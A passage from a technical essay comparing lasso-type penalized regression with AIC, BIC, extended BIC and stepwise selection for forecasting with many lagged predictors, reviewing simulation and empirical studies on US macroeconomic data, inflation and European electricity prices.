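| EBIC, $\gamma=1$ | 3.91 | 0.01 | 4.41 | 0.01 |

The stricter cut-offs also exclude more of the useful features. At $T = 250$, with a feature and errors that both have variance 1, a coefficient must be about 0.25 to have an even chance of passing at $\gamma = 1$, compared with 0.15 under BIC. If many features have small effects, a forecaster would lose many useful ones.

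How large $\gamma$ should be follows from comparing the cut-off with the largest noise t-statistic. Suppose $N$ grows in proportion to $T^\kappa$, so that $\log N \approx \kappa\log T$. The square of the cut-off is $(1 + 2\gamma\kappa)\log T$, and the square of the largest noise t-statistic is about $2\kappa\log T$. The cut-off is higher if

$$\gamma > 1 - \frac{1}{2\kappa}$$

Chen and Chen proved that, under this condition, the extended BIC selects the true model in large samples. The condition implies that ordinary BIC is enough only if $N$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$. As a rule of thumb for a single dataset, it requires $\gamma$ above 0.43 in the monthly example and above 0.61 in Nicholson and Yan's.

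Luo and Chen (2011), in *Extended BIC for linear regression models with diverging number of relevant features*, show that the guarantee still holds when the number of useful features grows with the sample. But the extended BIC still selects a model with zero residual variance, because its penalty at $m = T$, though larger than BIC's, is finite. Foygel and Drton's version of the prior therefore gives no probability to models above some maximum size, which the forecaster has to set. Their proofs also assume independent observations and so don't cover regressions on lagged values.

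### How the lasso copes

When several sets of coefficients fit equally well, the lasso's penalty favors the set whose absolute values have the smallest sum. In the two-quarter example, that sum is 5 for $(2, 3, 0)$ and 3 for $(0, 1, 2)$. No other exact fit has a sum as small as 3, so the lasso's solution approaches $(0, 1, 2)$ as $\lambda$ falls toward zero, and its forecast for the next quarter approaches 1. The data give no reason to prefer this to a forecast of 5, and it would be a good forecast only if the true coefficients are small or few.

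That solution has two nonzero coefficients for two observations, and in general the lasso needs at most $T$. Suppose a solution had more than $T$. Their columns would be linearly dependent, so it would be possible to move the coefficients in some direction without changing the fit. Along that direction, the sum of absolute values changes at a constant rate until some coefficient reaches zero. If the rate isn't zero, moving one way lowers the penalty, so the original coefficients weren't a solution after all. If it is zero, moving until a coefficient disappears costs nothing. Repeating this leaves at most $T$ features. (Subtracting the mean from every series lowers the limit to $T - 1$.)

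The lasso can select at most as many predictors as there are observations. This limit rarely matters if few predictors are useful, but it could matter for a forecaster with 60 observations and several hundred weak predictors. The elastic net has no such limit, because adding its ridge penalty to the predictors' cross-product matrix makes that matrix invertible for any number of predictors.

To see how much accuracy the lasso loses to a long list of candidates, suppose again that the features are uncorrelated. Keeping out nearly all the useless ones requires a threshold of about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard errors, and the lasso shrinks every large coefficient by that amount. With $m_0$ useful features, all with large coefficients, the extra error is about

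$$\frac{m_0\,(2\log N + 1)\,\sigma^2}{T}$$

With three useful features and $T = 250$, this is 13% of $\sigma^2$ for 132 candidates and 18% for 1,068. Least squares on the three right features would add 1.2%. So not knowing which features matter adds a lot of error, but making the list eight times longer adds only five percentage points. A lower $\lambda$ would forecast better, since a few useless features with tiny coefficients do little harm.

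Formal results give the same rate, $m_0\log N/T$, even when features are correlated, as long as no small group of features is close to collinear. This condition is hard to guarantee for neighboring lags of a slow-moving series.

Many of the proofs also exclude AR-X models, as Ing (2020) points out in *Model Selection for High-Dimensional Linear Regression with Dependent Observations*. Some treat the predictors as fixed numbers and the errors as independent. A 2015 result by Basu and Michailidis allows both to be time series but requires them to be independent of each other. An AR-X model violates this condition because the target's own lags contain past errors. The result also limits how strongly the predictors can move together, and Ing gives an example of an AR-X model that exceeds this limit as $N$ grows.

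This is a gap in particular theorems and doesn't show that the lasso fails. Other results, including some by Basu and Michailidis, cover the lasso in vector autoregressions, where every predictor is a lagged value. An AR-X model is one equation of a vector autoregression if the exogenous series also follow a vector autoregression.

### Greedy selection with a high-dimensional AIC

Ing's own method combines a stepwise search with a stricter version of AIC, and its guarantees do cover stationary AR-X models. It works like this:

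1. Start with an empty model, whose residual is the target itself.
2. Find the feature with the largest correlation, positive or negative, with the current residual, and add it.
3. Re-estimate all the selected coefficients by least squares, and compute the new residual.
4. Repeat up to a maximum number of steps proportional to $\sqrt{T/\log N}$.
5. Score the model from each step, and keep the one with the lowest score.

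Steps 1 to 3 are the orthogonal greedy algorithm. Forward stepwise selection differs slightly because it also accounts for each candidate feature's overlap with the features already in the model.

The score is the high-dimensional AIC, or HDAIC:

$$\text{HDAIC} = \left(1 + \frac{c\,m\log N}{T}\right)\hat\sigma^2$$

For small models, the log of HDAIC is approximately $\log\hat\sigma^2 + c\,m\log N/T$, which is AIC with $c\log N$ in place of 2. At $c = 2$ and $N = 132$, the penalty per predictor is 9.8, so despite its name HDAIC is stricter than BIC at $T = 250$, where BIC's penalty is 5.5. The theory requires $c$ to exceed a value that depends on unknown features of the data, and Ing offers a data-driven way to choose $c$.

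The maximum in step 4 matters because a perfect fit gives an HDAIC of zero, the lowest possible score. For Nicholson and Yan's data, $\sqrt{T/\log N}$ is about 6, so the theory is meant for models with a handful of features.

Ing proves how fast the extra forecast error shrinks in three situations, which differ in how the coefficients fall off when sorted from largest to smallest:

| Sorted coefficients | Features worth keeping | Extra error shrinks like |
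|---|---|---|
| $m_0$ are nonzero and the rest are zero | $m_0$ | $m_0\log N/T$ |
| Fall exponentially | about $\log T$ | $\log T\,\log N/T$ |
| Fall like $j^{-a}$, for the $j$-th largest | about $(T/\log N)^{1/(2a)}$ | $(\log N/T)^{1-1/(2a)}$ |

The last row comes from balancing two sources of error. Keeping only the $m$ largest coefficients adds an error of about $m^{1-2a}$ from the omitted features, and estimating the kept coefficients adds about $m\log N/T$. The two errors are equal when $m$ is the number of features in the middle column.

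HDAIC reaches all three rates even when the forecaster doesn't know which situation applies. No other method that adds features one at a time and then picks a stopping point can achieve better rates.

When a fixed number of features matter, the lasso's rate is the same as Ing's. When coefficients fall like $j^{-a}$, Negahban and colleagues' 2012 bound for the lasso is larger than Ing's by a factor of $\log N$, or about 5 with 132 candidates. But both are upper bounds, so the lasso's actual error could be smaller than its bound. Ing's result for $m_0$ nonzero coefficients also requires all of them to stay above some fixed size, which the lasso's result doesn't.

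Ing's condition on correlations is milder than the lasso's irrepresentable condition. Regressing any left-out feature on a small set of others must give coefficients whose absolute values add up to less than a constant, which can exceed 1. The shocks that drive the series can't have much heavier tails than a normal distribution, an assumption that is doubtful for daily financial returns. The rates also describe forecasts of an independent copy of the data.

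### What a natural ordering of lags is worth

The factor $\log N$ arises from using the data to choose predictors from an unordered list. It doesn't arise when choosing the order of a pure autoregression, because the sequence of models (lag 1, then lags 1 and 2, and so on) is fixed in advance and the data are used only to choose how many lags to include. Ing shows that estimating $m$ lags then adds about $m/T$ to the forecast error, instead of $m\log N/T$.

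In the previous section's example, leaving out all lags beyond $m$ adds $\sigma^2/m^2$ to the forecast error. With a natural ordering and $T = 250$, the best choice was 8 lags, with an extra error of 4.8%. If the same useful features are scattered in an unknown order among 132 candidates, estimating each one adds 4.9 times as much error, so the best choice falls to 5 features and the extra error rises to about 14%. These figures leave out constants that the theory doesn't determine, but a gap this large is the best argument for the older search that adds lags in order.

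The argument applies fully only to own lags. As Ing notes, the features in an AR-X model have no natural ordering. For example, there is no general reason to put lag 2 of inflation before lag 1 of unemployment, or after it. A common-lag search imposes an ordering by adding each lag for all the exogenous series at once. Going by the rates alone, this helps if more than about one in $\log N$ of the features it includes are useful, which is one in five for $N = 132$. In the quarterly interest rate example, the threshold is about one in three, and three of the ten features in the smallest adequate common-lag model are useful, so the two approaches are roughly even. If only a few of 88 exogenous series mattered, the ordered search would do much worse.

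An ordering also helps because, as Ing points out, the existing methods for combining the strengths of AIC and BIC need one, so they don't carry over to a search among unordered features.

### BIC and extended BIC along the lasso path

The lasso path ends in a perfect fit when $N > T$, so a forecaster who uses BIC to set the penalty runs into the perfect-fit problem again. Cubadda, Margaritella and Prifti (2026), in *Broken Adaptive Ridge in High-Dimensional Vector Autoregressions*, show how much this matters in simulations of systems with 20 to 320 series and one lag, where each equation had as many candidate predictors as there were series. Each series depended on 1, 2, 5 or 10 of these predictors, and the samples had 50, 100 or 500 observations.

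They compared the lasso, two versions of the adaptive lasso, SCAD and broken adaptive ridge (BAR). BAR repeats a ridge regression, each time penalizing a coefficient more heavily if its last estimate was small. In the limit, it sets small coefficients to zero and hardly shrinks large ones. With a threshold of 0.10, BAR would shrink an estimate of 0.60 to 0.596, while the lasso would shrink it to 0.50.

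The study fit each method at 100 values of $\lambda$, from the strongest penalty (position 1) to the weakest (position 100). The table shows the median position that each criterion selected, with $\gamma = 0.5$ for the extended BIC.

| | Criterion | Lasso | Adaptive lasso, from lasso | Adaptive lasso, from ridge | SCAD | BAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $N \le T$ | BIC | 13 | 56 | 22 | 20 | 75 |
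| | EBIC | 13 | 55 | 20 | 17 | 62 |
| $N > T$ | BIC | 100 | 100 | 37 | 99 | 96 |
| | EBIC | 1 | 1 | 6 | 16 | 49 |

BIC and the extended BIC nearly agree on the lasso penalty when observations outnumber predictors. Otherwise, BIC's median choice is the weakest penalty on the grid, and the extended BIC's is the strongest.

Once the lasso has selected as many features as it can, its residuals shrink in proportion to $\lambda$. Halving $\lambda$ then quarters the residual variance, which lowers BIC by 1.39 without adding any features. BIC keeps falling as $\lambda$ shrinks, so it selects the smallest $\lambda$ on the grid.

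The extended BIC has the same flaw, but at smaller values of $\lambda$. With 50 observations, BIC's total penalty can't exceed 3.9, so any model whose residual variance is below 2% of the target's scores better than the empty model. With 320 candidates, the extended BIC's total penalty can reach 9.7, which lowers that threshold to 0.006%. By a rough calculation, on a grid that ends at a hundredth of its largest $\lambda$, BIC would pick the smallest $\lambda$ and the extended BIC would pick one near the largest, as in the table. If the grid went down to a ten-thousandth, the extended BIC would probably pick the smallest $\lambda$ too.

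So the table depends on the range of the penalty grid. The limits that Cubadda and colleagues give are for BAR. The weakest penalty is $0.001\log N/T$, and the strongest is the one above which the first pass selects nothing. If the lasso's grid also starts where the model becomes empty, as is usual, position 1 is a model with no features or almost none.

Their detailed results support this reading. With 320 series, 50 observations and one true feature per equation, the lasso with the extended BIC selected about 0.1 features per equation. It selected the true feature, the series' own last value with a coefficient of 0.5, only 7% of the time. Yet that feature's t-statistic is typically around 4, well above the extended BIC's cut-off of 3.1.

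This happens because the lasso shrinks coefficients. When the true lag enters the path, its coefficient is still close to zero, so it barely improves the fit but adds the criterion's full penalty for an extra coefficient. The improvement doesn't offset that penalty until $\lambda$ falls to about 1.9 standard errors. By then around 17 useless features have also entered, each adding the same penalty, so no model on the path scores lower than the empty one. Re-estimating each model by least squares before scoring it would avoid this, because the model with only the true lag would then score lower than the empty model.

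The lasso's almost empty model still forecast more accurately than the larger models in this design. Its root MSFE was 0.116, about what a forecaster would get by always predicting the average. BAR selected 3.8 features per equation and had an error of 0.129, while SCAD selected 11.3 and had an error of 0.143. With so little data, a criterion that tends to select too few predictors forecasts better than one that tends to select too many.

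Cubadda and colleagues recommend the extended BIC for choosing the penalty and use it in their own inflation forecasts, though they say that their theory doesn't cover a $\lambda$ chosen this way. Whichever criterion a forecaster uses, a selected $\lambda$ at either end of the grid suggests a problem, because the score may have no minimum inside the grid. Rolling validation is safer than an information criterion when $N > T$, because a perfect fit to the estimation data doesn't by itself improve the validation score.

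## Which has produced better forecasts, and why?

The lasso has forecast better than AIC or BIC lag selection in most published comparisons, in one case with less than a fifth of the mean squared forecast error (MSFE). But the widest gaps come from tests where the AIC and BIC models also forecast worse than a simple average of past values, which should rarely happen with a sensible search. When both methods work with the same lags and plenty of data, the difference can be under 1%.

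### The lasso against a common-lag search

The most direct comparison is by Nicholson and Yan, who tested their online penalty updates against a common-lag search using AIC and BIC. They also included the sample mean, which forecasts the average of all past values. The simulation also included a random walk, which forecasts the latest value. The table gives each method's MSFE divided by that of a lasso with a fixed penalty.

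| Method | Simulation | Federal funds rate | Consumer prices | Real GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso, fixed penalty | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sample mean | 2.84 | 1.07 | 2.13 | 2.61 |
| Random walk | 4.44 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Common-lag search, AIC | 5.16 | 2.74 | 1.71 | 1.31 |
| Common-lag search, BIC | 5.40 | 3.15 | 1.49 | 1.30 |

In the simulation, the true model's nonzero coefficients were at scattered lags, which favors the lasso over a common-lag search.

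That doesn't explain why the AIC and BIC models did so badly. The lasso's expected MSFE can't be below $\sigma^2$, so AIC's was at least about $5.2\sigma^2$. Least squares on all 132 candidate features would probably have done better, since the previous section's formula for independent normal features gives it an average MSFE of about $3.6\sigma^2$ over the test period.

BIC's result is even harder to understand. The search includes the empty model, which forecasts the sample mean. BIC's penalty per feature is so large that a model must fit far better than the empty one to be selected over it, and by a rough calculation such a model should also forecast better. But the BIC models had almost twice the sample mean's MSFE. BIC's penalty is probably not the cause. The problem may be in the code.

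The results for the three US series are more believable. For consumer prices and GDP, the AIC and BIC models beat the sample mean, and the lasso's MSFE was 23% to 42% lower than theirs. For the federal funds rate, the AIC and BIC models had about three times the lasso's MSFE, but the lasso was only 7% better than the sample mean. Nicholson and Yan transformed every series to make it stationary, so the target is probably the quarterly change in the rate, which is much harder to forecast than its level. The rate also swung widely around 1980, and least squares models fitted partly to those years may have made forecasts far too large for the calmer years after 1997.

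This comparison doesn't show whether the lasso scores models better than AIC or BIC, because the approaches also differed in which models they could select and how much they shrank the coefficients. A fairer test would have included BIC applied to the lasso path or a search over individual lags.

### Larger systems of US and Canadian data

Nicholson and colleagues made similar comparisons in the 2017 version of their *VARX-L* paper, with several target series at once. They forecast three sets of quarterly data, using up to four lags of every series:

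- 20 US indicators, with another 20 as exogenous series
- 40 US indicators, with another 128 as exogenous series
- four Canadian indicators, with 20 US indicators as exogenous series

The test periods ran from 1992 or 1993 to 2007, so they exclude the financial crisis. The table gives the MSFE relative to the sample mean.

| | 20 US series | 40 US series | 4 Canadian series |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One quarter ahead** | | | |
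| Lasso | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| BIC | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| AIC | 5.02 | 1.98 | 1.37 |
| **Four quarters ahead** | | | |
| Lasso | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| BIC | 1.16 | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| AIC | 7.84 | 2.51 | 1.77 |

AIC failed, as expected from the previous section. Four lags of 20 US series and 20 exogenous ones make 160 features per equation, and the estimation samples had fewer than 200 quarters. AIC's penalty is too weak to rule out models of that size.

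BIC's errors were more moderate. The lasso's MSFE one quarter ahead was 15% lower than BIC's with 20 US series, 22% lower with 40, and only 4% lower with the Canadian data. BIC's score of 1.00 for the 40 US series means it almost always chose the empty model or one very close to it. Four quarters ahead, even the lasso beat the sample mean by only 2% to 8%.

The Canadian test helps to separate the effect of the exogenous series from the rest, because Nicholson and colleagues repeated it without them. One quarter ahead, the results were:

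| | With US series | Without US series |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.841 | 0.847 |
| BIC | 0.879 | 0.879 |
| AIC | 1.368 | 0.919 |

BIC never selected a US series. A single shared lag of all 20 would have added 80 coefficients across the four equations, which is a lot to justify with fewer than 200 observations. Leaving them out did little harm to BIC's forecasts, since the US series lowered the lasso's MSFE by less than 1%, though by 5% four quarters ahead. AIC did include them, and its MSFE rose by almost half. Without any exogenous series, all three methods were within 9% of each other.

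A version of the lasso that treats a series' own lags as one group and the lags of other series as another had a mean squared forecast error about 3% to 4% lower than the plain lasso's one quarter ahead on both US datasets. Nicholson and colleagues also tested which methods were statistically distinguishable from the best, and the AIC and BIC models were never in the best group.

### What the simulations in *VARX-L* show

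Nicholson and colleagues also simulated systems of five target series and five exogenous series with four lags, which makes 40 features per equation. Each dataset had 100 observations, with the last third used for testing. The errors had a variance of 0.01 in each target series, so the lowest possible total MSFE is 0.05. The table shows their results divided by this number.

| True nonzero coefficients | Lasso | AIC | BIC | Sample mean |
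|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random tenth of them | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 28 |
| Some of those at lags 1 and 4 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 11 |
| Own lags 1 and 4, exogenous lags 1 and 4 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 33 |
| All of them | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| All of those at lag 4, none at lags 1 to 3 | 1.6 | 20 | 20 | 11 |

Least squares on all 40 features should score about 2.2 in this design. AIC scored close to that in most rows, so it was probably selecting a model close to the full one.

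A working AIC or BIC search should not score 20, as both do in the last row. The true model uses only lag 4, but the search can reach the full four-lag model, which contains it. Lag 4 improves the fit so much that both AIC and BIC should choose the full model by a wide margin and score about 2.2. Nicholson and colleagues attribute the high scores to the common-lag restriction, but that restriction should only make the search include the useless lags 1 to 3.

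Nicholson and Yan fitted their own AIC and BIC models with *BigVAR*, the software package that accompanies *VARX-L*, so a single software fault could explain the odd results in both papers. I wouldn't rely much on a ratio of five or more from either simulation. The ratios of 1.5 to 2 in the other rows are plausible for least squares with 40 features and fewer than 100 observations.

The lasso's MSFE was about a third lower than BIC's even in the row where every coefficient is nonzero. Its advantage there can't come from finding the right predictors, because none are useless. With so few observations, many of the true coefficients were too small to estimate well, and shrinking them or setting them to zero reduced the error.

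The lasso's advantage was smaller when the errors of the different series were correlated. Its MSFE was 27% lower than BIC's, compared with 45% lower when the errors were uncorrelated and the pattern of coefficients was the same.

### When both methods have the same lags

Ziel and Weron (2018), in *Day-ahead electricity price forecasting with high-dimensional structures*, come closer to a like-for-like comparison. In most European electricity markets, a daily auction sets prices for all 24 hours of the next day. Ziel and Weron forecast these prices for 12 markets, re-estimating their models every day on two years of data. Eleven of the tests covered four years, from 2012 to 2016. The models used only past prices and calendar effects, so they are autoregressions without exogenous series.

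One study compared 58 models by how far each one's mean absolute error was above that of the best model in each market, averaged across markets. Two of the models treated the prices as a single hourly series with up to 196 lags, a little over eight days. One chose the number of lags by AIC, and the other used a lasso on the same lags.

| Model | Error above the best model |
|---|---|
| One hourly series, lag order by AIC | 1.90% |
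| One hourly series, lasso on the same lags | 1.25% |
| Separate model for each hour, lag order by AIC | 11.84% |
| Separate model for each hour, hand-picked features | 3.36% |
| Separate model for each hour, lasso | 0.62% |

Given the same lags, the lasso's error was closer to the best model's than AIC's was, but by less than one percentage point. By root mean squared error the two were practically equal, at 1.95% and 2.00%. Two years of hourly prices provide more than 17,000 observations, so estimating 196 coefficients adds little error for shrinkage to reduce. For comparison, averaging the forecasts of two good lasso models lowered the error by about 0.9% compared with the better one.

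The gap was much larger in the models that treat each hour of the day separately. The AIC version could use only the prices for the same hour on the previous eight days, while the lasso could use all 24 hourly prices from those days, along with each day's lowest and highest price. For the early morning, the AIC version therefore couldn't use the previous day's midnight price, which is a better guide than the price at the same hour a day earlier.

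The hand-picked models used least squares on a short list of features: prices at the same hour one, two and seven days earlier; the previous day's lowest, highest and midnight prices; and the day of the week. They closed about three quarters of the gap between the AIC version and the lasso, so the choice of candidate features mattered much more here than the choice of method.

### Why the winner depends on signal strength

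Hastie and colleagues found that the lasso predicts better than best-subset selection when the signal is weak and worse when it is strong. The size of each coefficient relative to its standard error explains why. The table gives the expected extra error from one uncorrelated feature, in units of $\sigma^2/T$, when AIC and the lasso use the same threshold of 1.41 standard errors.

| True coefficient, in standard errors | AIC, best subset | Lasso |
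|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.64 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.84 |
| Very large | 1.00 | 3.00 |

The lasso does better for coefficients below about 1.6 standard errors and worse above that. Standard errors shrink as the sample grows, so the same coefficient can be below this threshold in a small sample and above it in a larger one. If the feature and the errors both have variance 1, a coefficient of 0.1 is 1.6 standard errors at $T = 250$ and 2.7 at $T = 730$.

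Most quarterly macroeconomic series belong in the part of the table where the lasso forecasts better. In the Canadian and US tests, the lasso explained only about a fifth of the variance one quarter ahead and almost none of it four quarters ahead. Those tests also had dozens or hundreds of candidate predictors, most of little use. Electricity prices are very different, because a few recent prices explain most of the variation and forecasters have years of daily data.

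In practice the two methods rarely use the same threshold. A lasso with a well-chosen penalty does better on strong features than it does in the table, because validation leads to a smaller $\lambda$ when shrinkage adds a lot of error.

### Selection or shrinkage?

The lasso drops some predictors and shrinks the coefficients of the rest, so its accuracy could come from either effect. Researchers in electricity price forecasting have argued about this for a decade.

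*Automated variable selection and shrinkage for day-ahead electricity price forecasting* (Uniejewski, Nowotarski and Weron, 2016) compared five kinds of procedure in three power markets. Single-step elimination and stepwise regression only select predictors, and ridge regression only shrinks coefficients. The lasso and the elastic net, which do both, forecast significantly better than commonly used models, and one elastic net performed best overall.

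Ziel and Weron conclude from this study that only shrinkage matters for forecast accuracy, and that selection mainly makes a model easier to interpret. That seems to go a bit further than the results, because the study's abstract doesn't list ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without selecting among them, as one of the methods that brought significant gains. Uniejewski's 2024 comparison supports the argument more strongly, since a penalty that never sets coefficients to exactly zero was consistently more accurate than the lasso.

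Uniejewski and Weron (2018) wrote in *Efficient Forecasting of Electricity Spot Prices with Expert and LASSO Models* that recent studies suggested the lasso generally beat other ways of selecting variables.

Grivas, Mandrup and Sauri challenge that view in *A Comparison of High-Dimensional Variable Selection Procedures for Electricity Spot Price Forecasting* (August 2026). They compared the lasso with several methods that select features by significance tests and then use plain least squares. They forecast hourly prices for Germany and Luxembourg, France, Spain, Finland, and the Oslo and Stockholm areas for every day from 2022 to 2025, which includes the European energy crisis. They re-estimated each model daily on the previous 731 days.

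Each hour's model could choose from 562 candidate features:

- 168 prices, one for each hour of the previous seven days
- 192 forecasts of electricity demand, for the day itself and the seven days before
- 192 forecasts of wind and solar generation for the same days
- four fuel and carbon prices
- six indicators for the day of the week

The method that did best against the lasso was boosting with multiple testing (BMT). Despite its name, BMT is a forward stepwise search that ends in a least squares fit. At each step it adds the candidate with the largest t-statistic, and it stops when no candidate passes a threshold.

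The threshold rises with the number of candidates. With 562 candidates, it starts at about 3.9 standard errors, compared with 1.4 for AIC and 2.6 for BIC at this sample size. This is close to the threshold for the extended BIC from the previous section.

The table gives each method's mean absolute error relative to a forecast that repeats the price from the same hour a week earlier. The average number of selected features is in parentheses.

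| Market | Lasso | Elastic net | BMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and Luxembourg | 0.443 (107) | 0.426 (99) | 0.428 (8) |
| Spain | 0.520 (132) | 0.497 (104) | 0.496 (7) |
| Finland | 0.535 (115) | 0.537 (134) | 0.528 (8) |
| France | 0.491 (122) | 0.470 (88) | 0.497 (8) |
| Oslo | 0.539 (131) | 0.517 (105) | 0.502 (4) |
| Stockholm | 0.555 (107) | 0.560 (130) | 0.554 (7) |
| Average | 0.514 | 0.501 | 0.501 |

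BMT matched the elastic net on average and beat the lasso by about 2.5%, with less than a tenth as many features. It was significantly more accurate than the lasso in Germany, Spain and Oslo at the 5% level, and in Finland at the 10% level. The lasso was significantly more accurate in France at the 10% level, and the difference in Stockholm was not significant. BMT took one to three seconds to re-estimate a day's 24 models, compared with roughly 40 seconds to two minutes for the lasso.

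When Grivas and colleagues averaged each day's 24 forecasts into a single daily price, BMT led by a wider margin, with 0.408 against 0.417 for the elastic net and 0.424 for the lasso.

So shrinkage isn't necessary for accurate forecasts of these prices. Estimating eight coefficients from 731 days adds only about 1% to the MSFE, so shrinkage could reduce the error very little. A model with 100 or more features does need shrinkage. OCMT, another method in the study, uses the same kind of test but adds every feature that passes at each stage instead of only the strongest. It selected between 257 and 305 features, most of them probably near-duplicates, and estimated their coefficients by least squares. Its average relative error was 0.69.

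The stopping rule may also explain why stepwise regression did badly in 2016 and well in 2026. A search that applies an ordinary 5% significance test to 562 useless, uncorrelated features will select about 28 of them. With BMT's threshold, it would select at least one only about 5% of the time.

This result calls for caution, partly because Grivas and colleagues chose the lasso's penalty by AIC, which tends to set it too low when there are this many candidates. In Ziel and Weron's tests, the Hannan–Quinn criterion set the lasso's penalty better than AIC or BIC did. Tuning the lasso that way, or by rolling validation, might have closed the 2.5% gap. The elastic net tied with BMT even though AIC also set its penalty.

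The researchers also have some stake in the outcome. Grivas co-wrote one of the two 2026 papers that introduced BMT. Mandrup works for Norlys Energy Trading, although it's not clear why a trader would prefer one method unless its forecasts were better. Nobody else seems to have repeated the comparison yet.

### Forecasting US inflation

Cubadda and colleagues forecast US consumer price inflation from 1990 to 2025. Their candidate predictors were four lags of inflation and the latest values of about 120 other monthly series. They estimated each model on the previous 30 years of data, or 41 years for forecasts from 2001 onward, and chose the penalty using the extended BIC.

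The table compares the root MSFE of two of the paper's methods with that of a one-lag autoregression. The second method, broken adaptive ridge (BAR), hardly shrinks large coefficients.

| Period | Method | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2019 | Lasso | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| | BAR | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.02 |
| 2020–2021 | Lasso | 0.84 | 1.05 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
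| | BAR | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.21 | 0.98 |
| 2022–2025 | Lasso | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 0.98 |
| | BAR | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 0.98 |

Before the pandemic, both methods beat the autoregression one month ahead. BAR's root MSFE was 14% lower than the autoregression's (26% lower in MSFE), and its forecasts were more accurate than those of every other method in the study by a statistically significant margin. The gains were 5% or less at horizons of three months or more, and there were none at 12 months.

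The adaptive lasso and SCAD, which Cubadda and colleagues also tested, had the same relative errors as the lasso, to two decimal places, at every horizon beyond one month. Methods this different give identical forecasts only if they select the same model, and the simplest explanation is that they selected no features at all, which makes the forecast the average of past values. If so, the small gains at three and six months come from the autoregression being slightly less accurate than that average, not from any predictor.

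Cubadda and colleagues' data transformations probably contribute to this. They used the ones the database recommends, which for consumer prices give the monthly *change* in inflation. That change is partly predictable one month ahead, because an unusually high month tends to be followed by a lower one, but it is close to unpredictable several months ahead.

The pandemic results cover only 24 months and depend on the estimation window. With a rolling window, the lasso's relative error one month ahead was 0.84 and BAR's was 1.10. When Cubadda and colleagues used all past data instead, the lasso's error fell to 0.76 and BAR's to 0.90. The lasso did best either way, possibly because of its shrinkage. Many series took extreme values in the spring of 2020, and unshrunk coefficients turn extreme values into extreme forecasts.

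Using all past data raised BAR's relative error 12 months ahead from 1.02 to 1.37 in 1990–2019, while the other methods stayed at 1.00. BAR performed poorly at that horizon in 2009, just after the financial crisis, so a few very bad forecasts may account for most of the difference.

These tests show only how much a penalized regression gains over the simplest autoregression, because they don't include an AIC or BIC search. The gain is moderate at one month and very small after that. The euro area study by Tonini and colleagues compared the lasso with an autoregression chosen by BIC, and the ordinary lasso was less accurate at both 12 and 24 months.

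### Are economic data sparse at all?

The lasso and BMT both work best when a few features carry most of the information. Many economists doubt this is true of economic data. Nicholson and colleagues cite a 1984 paper by Robert Litterman for the view that useful information is spread in small amounts across many series.

Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri tested the assumption that only a few predictors matter in *Economic Predictions with Big Data* (2021). They fitted Bayesian regressions to six datasets from macroeconomics, microeconomics and finance, including one for forecasting US industrial production. Their prior gives each coefficient some probability of being exactly zero and shrinks the others, and they estimated both that probability and the amount of shrinkage from the data. Only one dataset, on crime rates, clearly favored a model with few predictors. The others supported a wide range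 of models, many of them with a lot of predictors. The paper calls the usual finding of a small model an "illusion of sparsity" because it often results from using a method that assumes a small model.

Fava and Lopes replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity* (2021). They reran the analysis with different priors for the nonzero coefficients and got a different answer. The answer depends on the prior because a weak predictor with a heavily shrunk coefficient gives nearly the same forecast as no predictor, which makes the two hard to tell apart from the data.

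The way the forecaster writes the predictors also matters. *The Fragility of Sparsity* (Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard, 2023) shows that choices with no effect on least squares, such as which category to leave out of a set of indicators, can change estimates that rely on sparsity by two standard errors or more. The paper studies estimates of effects rather than forecasts, but the same problem affects lags. In the earlier unemployment example, the lasso missed a relationship that takes two coefficients in levels, but it would easily have found the same relationship in changes, where it takes only one.

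Forecast comparisons also can't settle whether the data are sparse. Nicholson and colleagues tested a Bayesian method that, like ridge regression, shrinks every coefficient and drops none. On the 20 US series it had an MSFE of 0.94 relative to the sample mean, against 0.81 for the lasso. They take this as evidence that dropping features is important. But the method also lost to the lasso in their simulation where every coefficient was nonzero, with an MSFE 47% higher. Since it loses even when there is nothing to drop, its loss on the US data is weak evidence that those data are sparse.

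Whether many predictors matter or only a few is also less important for forecasting than for understanding the economy. Leaving out predictors with small true effects can improve a forecast, so a small model may forecast best even if every predictor matters. BMT needed only four to eight predictors for electricity prices, but that doesn't mean only a few matter, because prices in neighboring hours are so similar that one of them can stand in for the rest.
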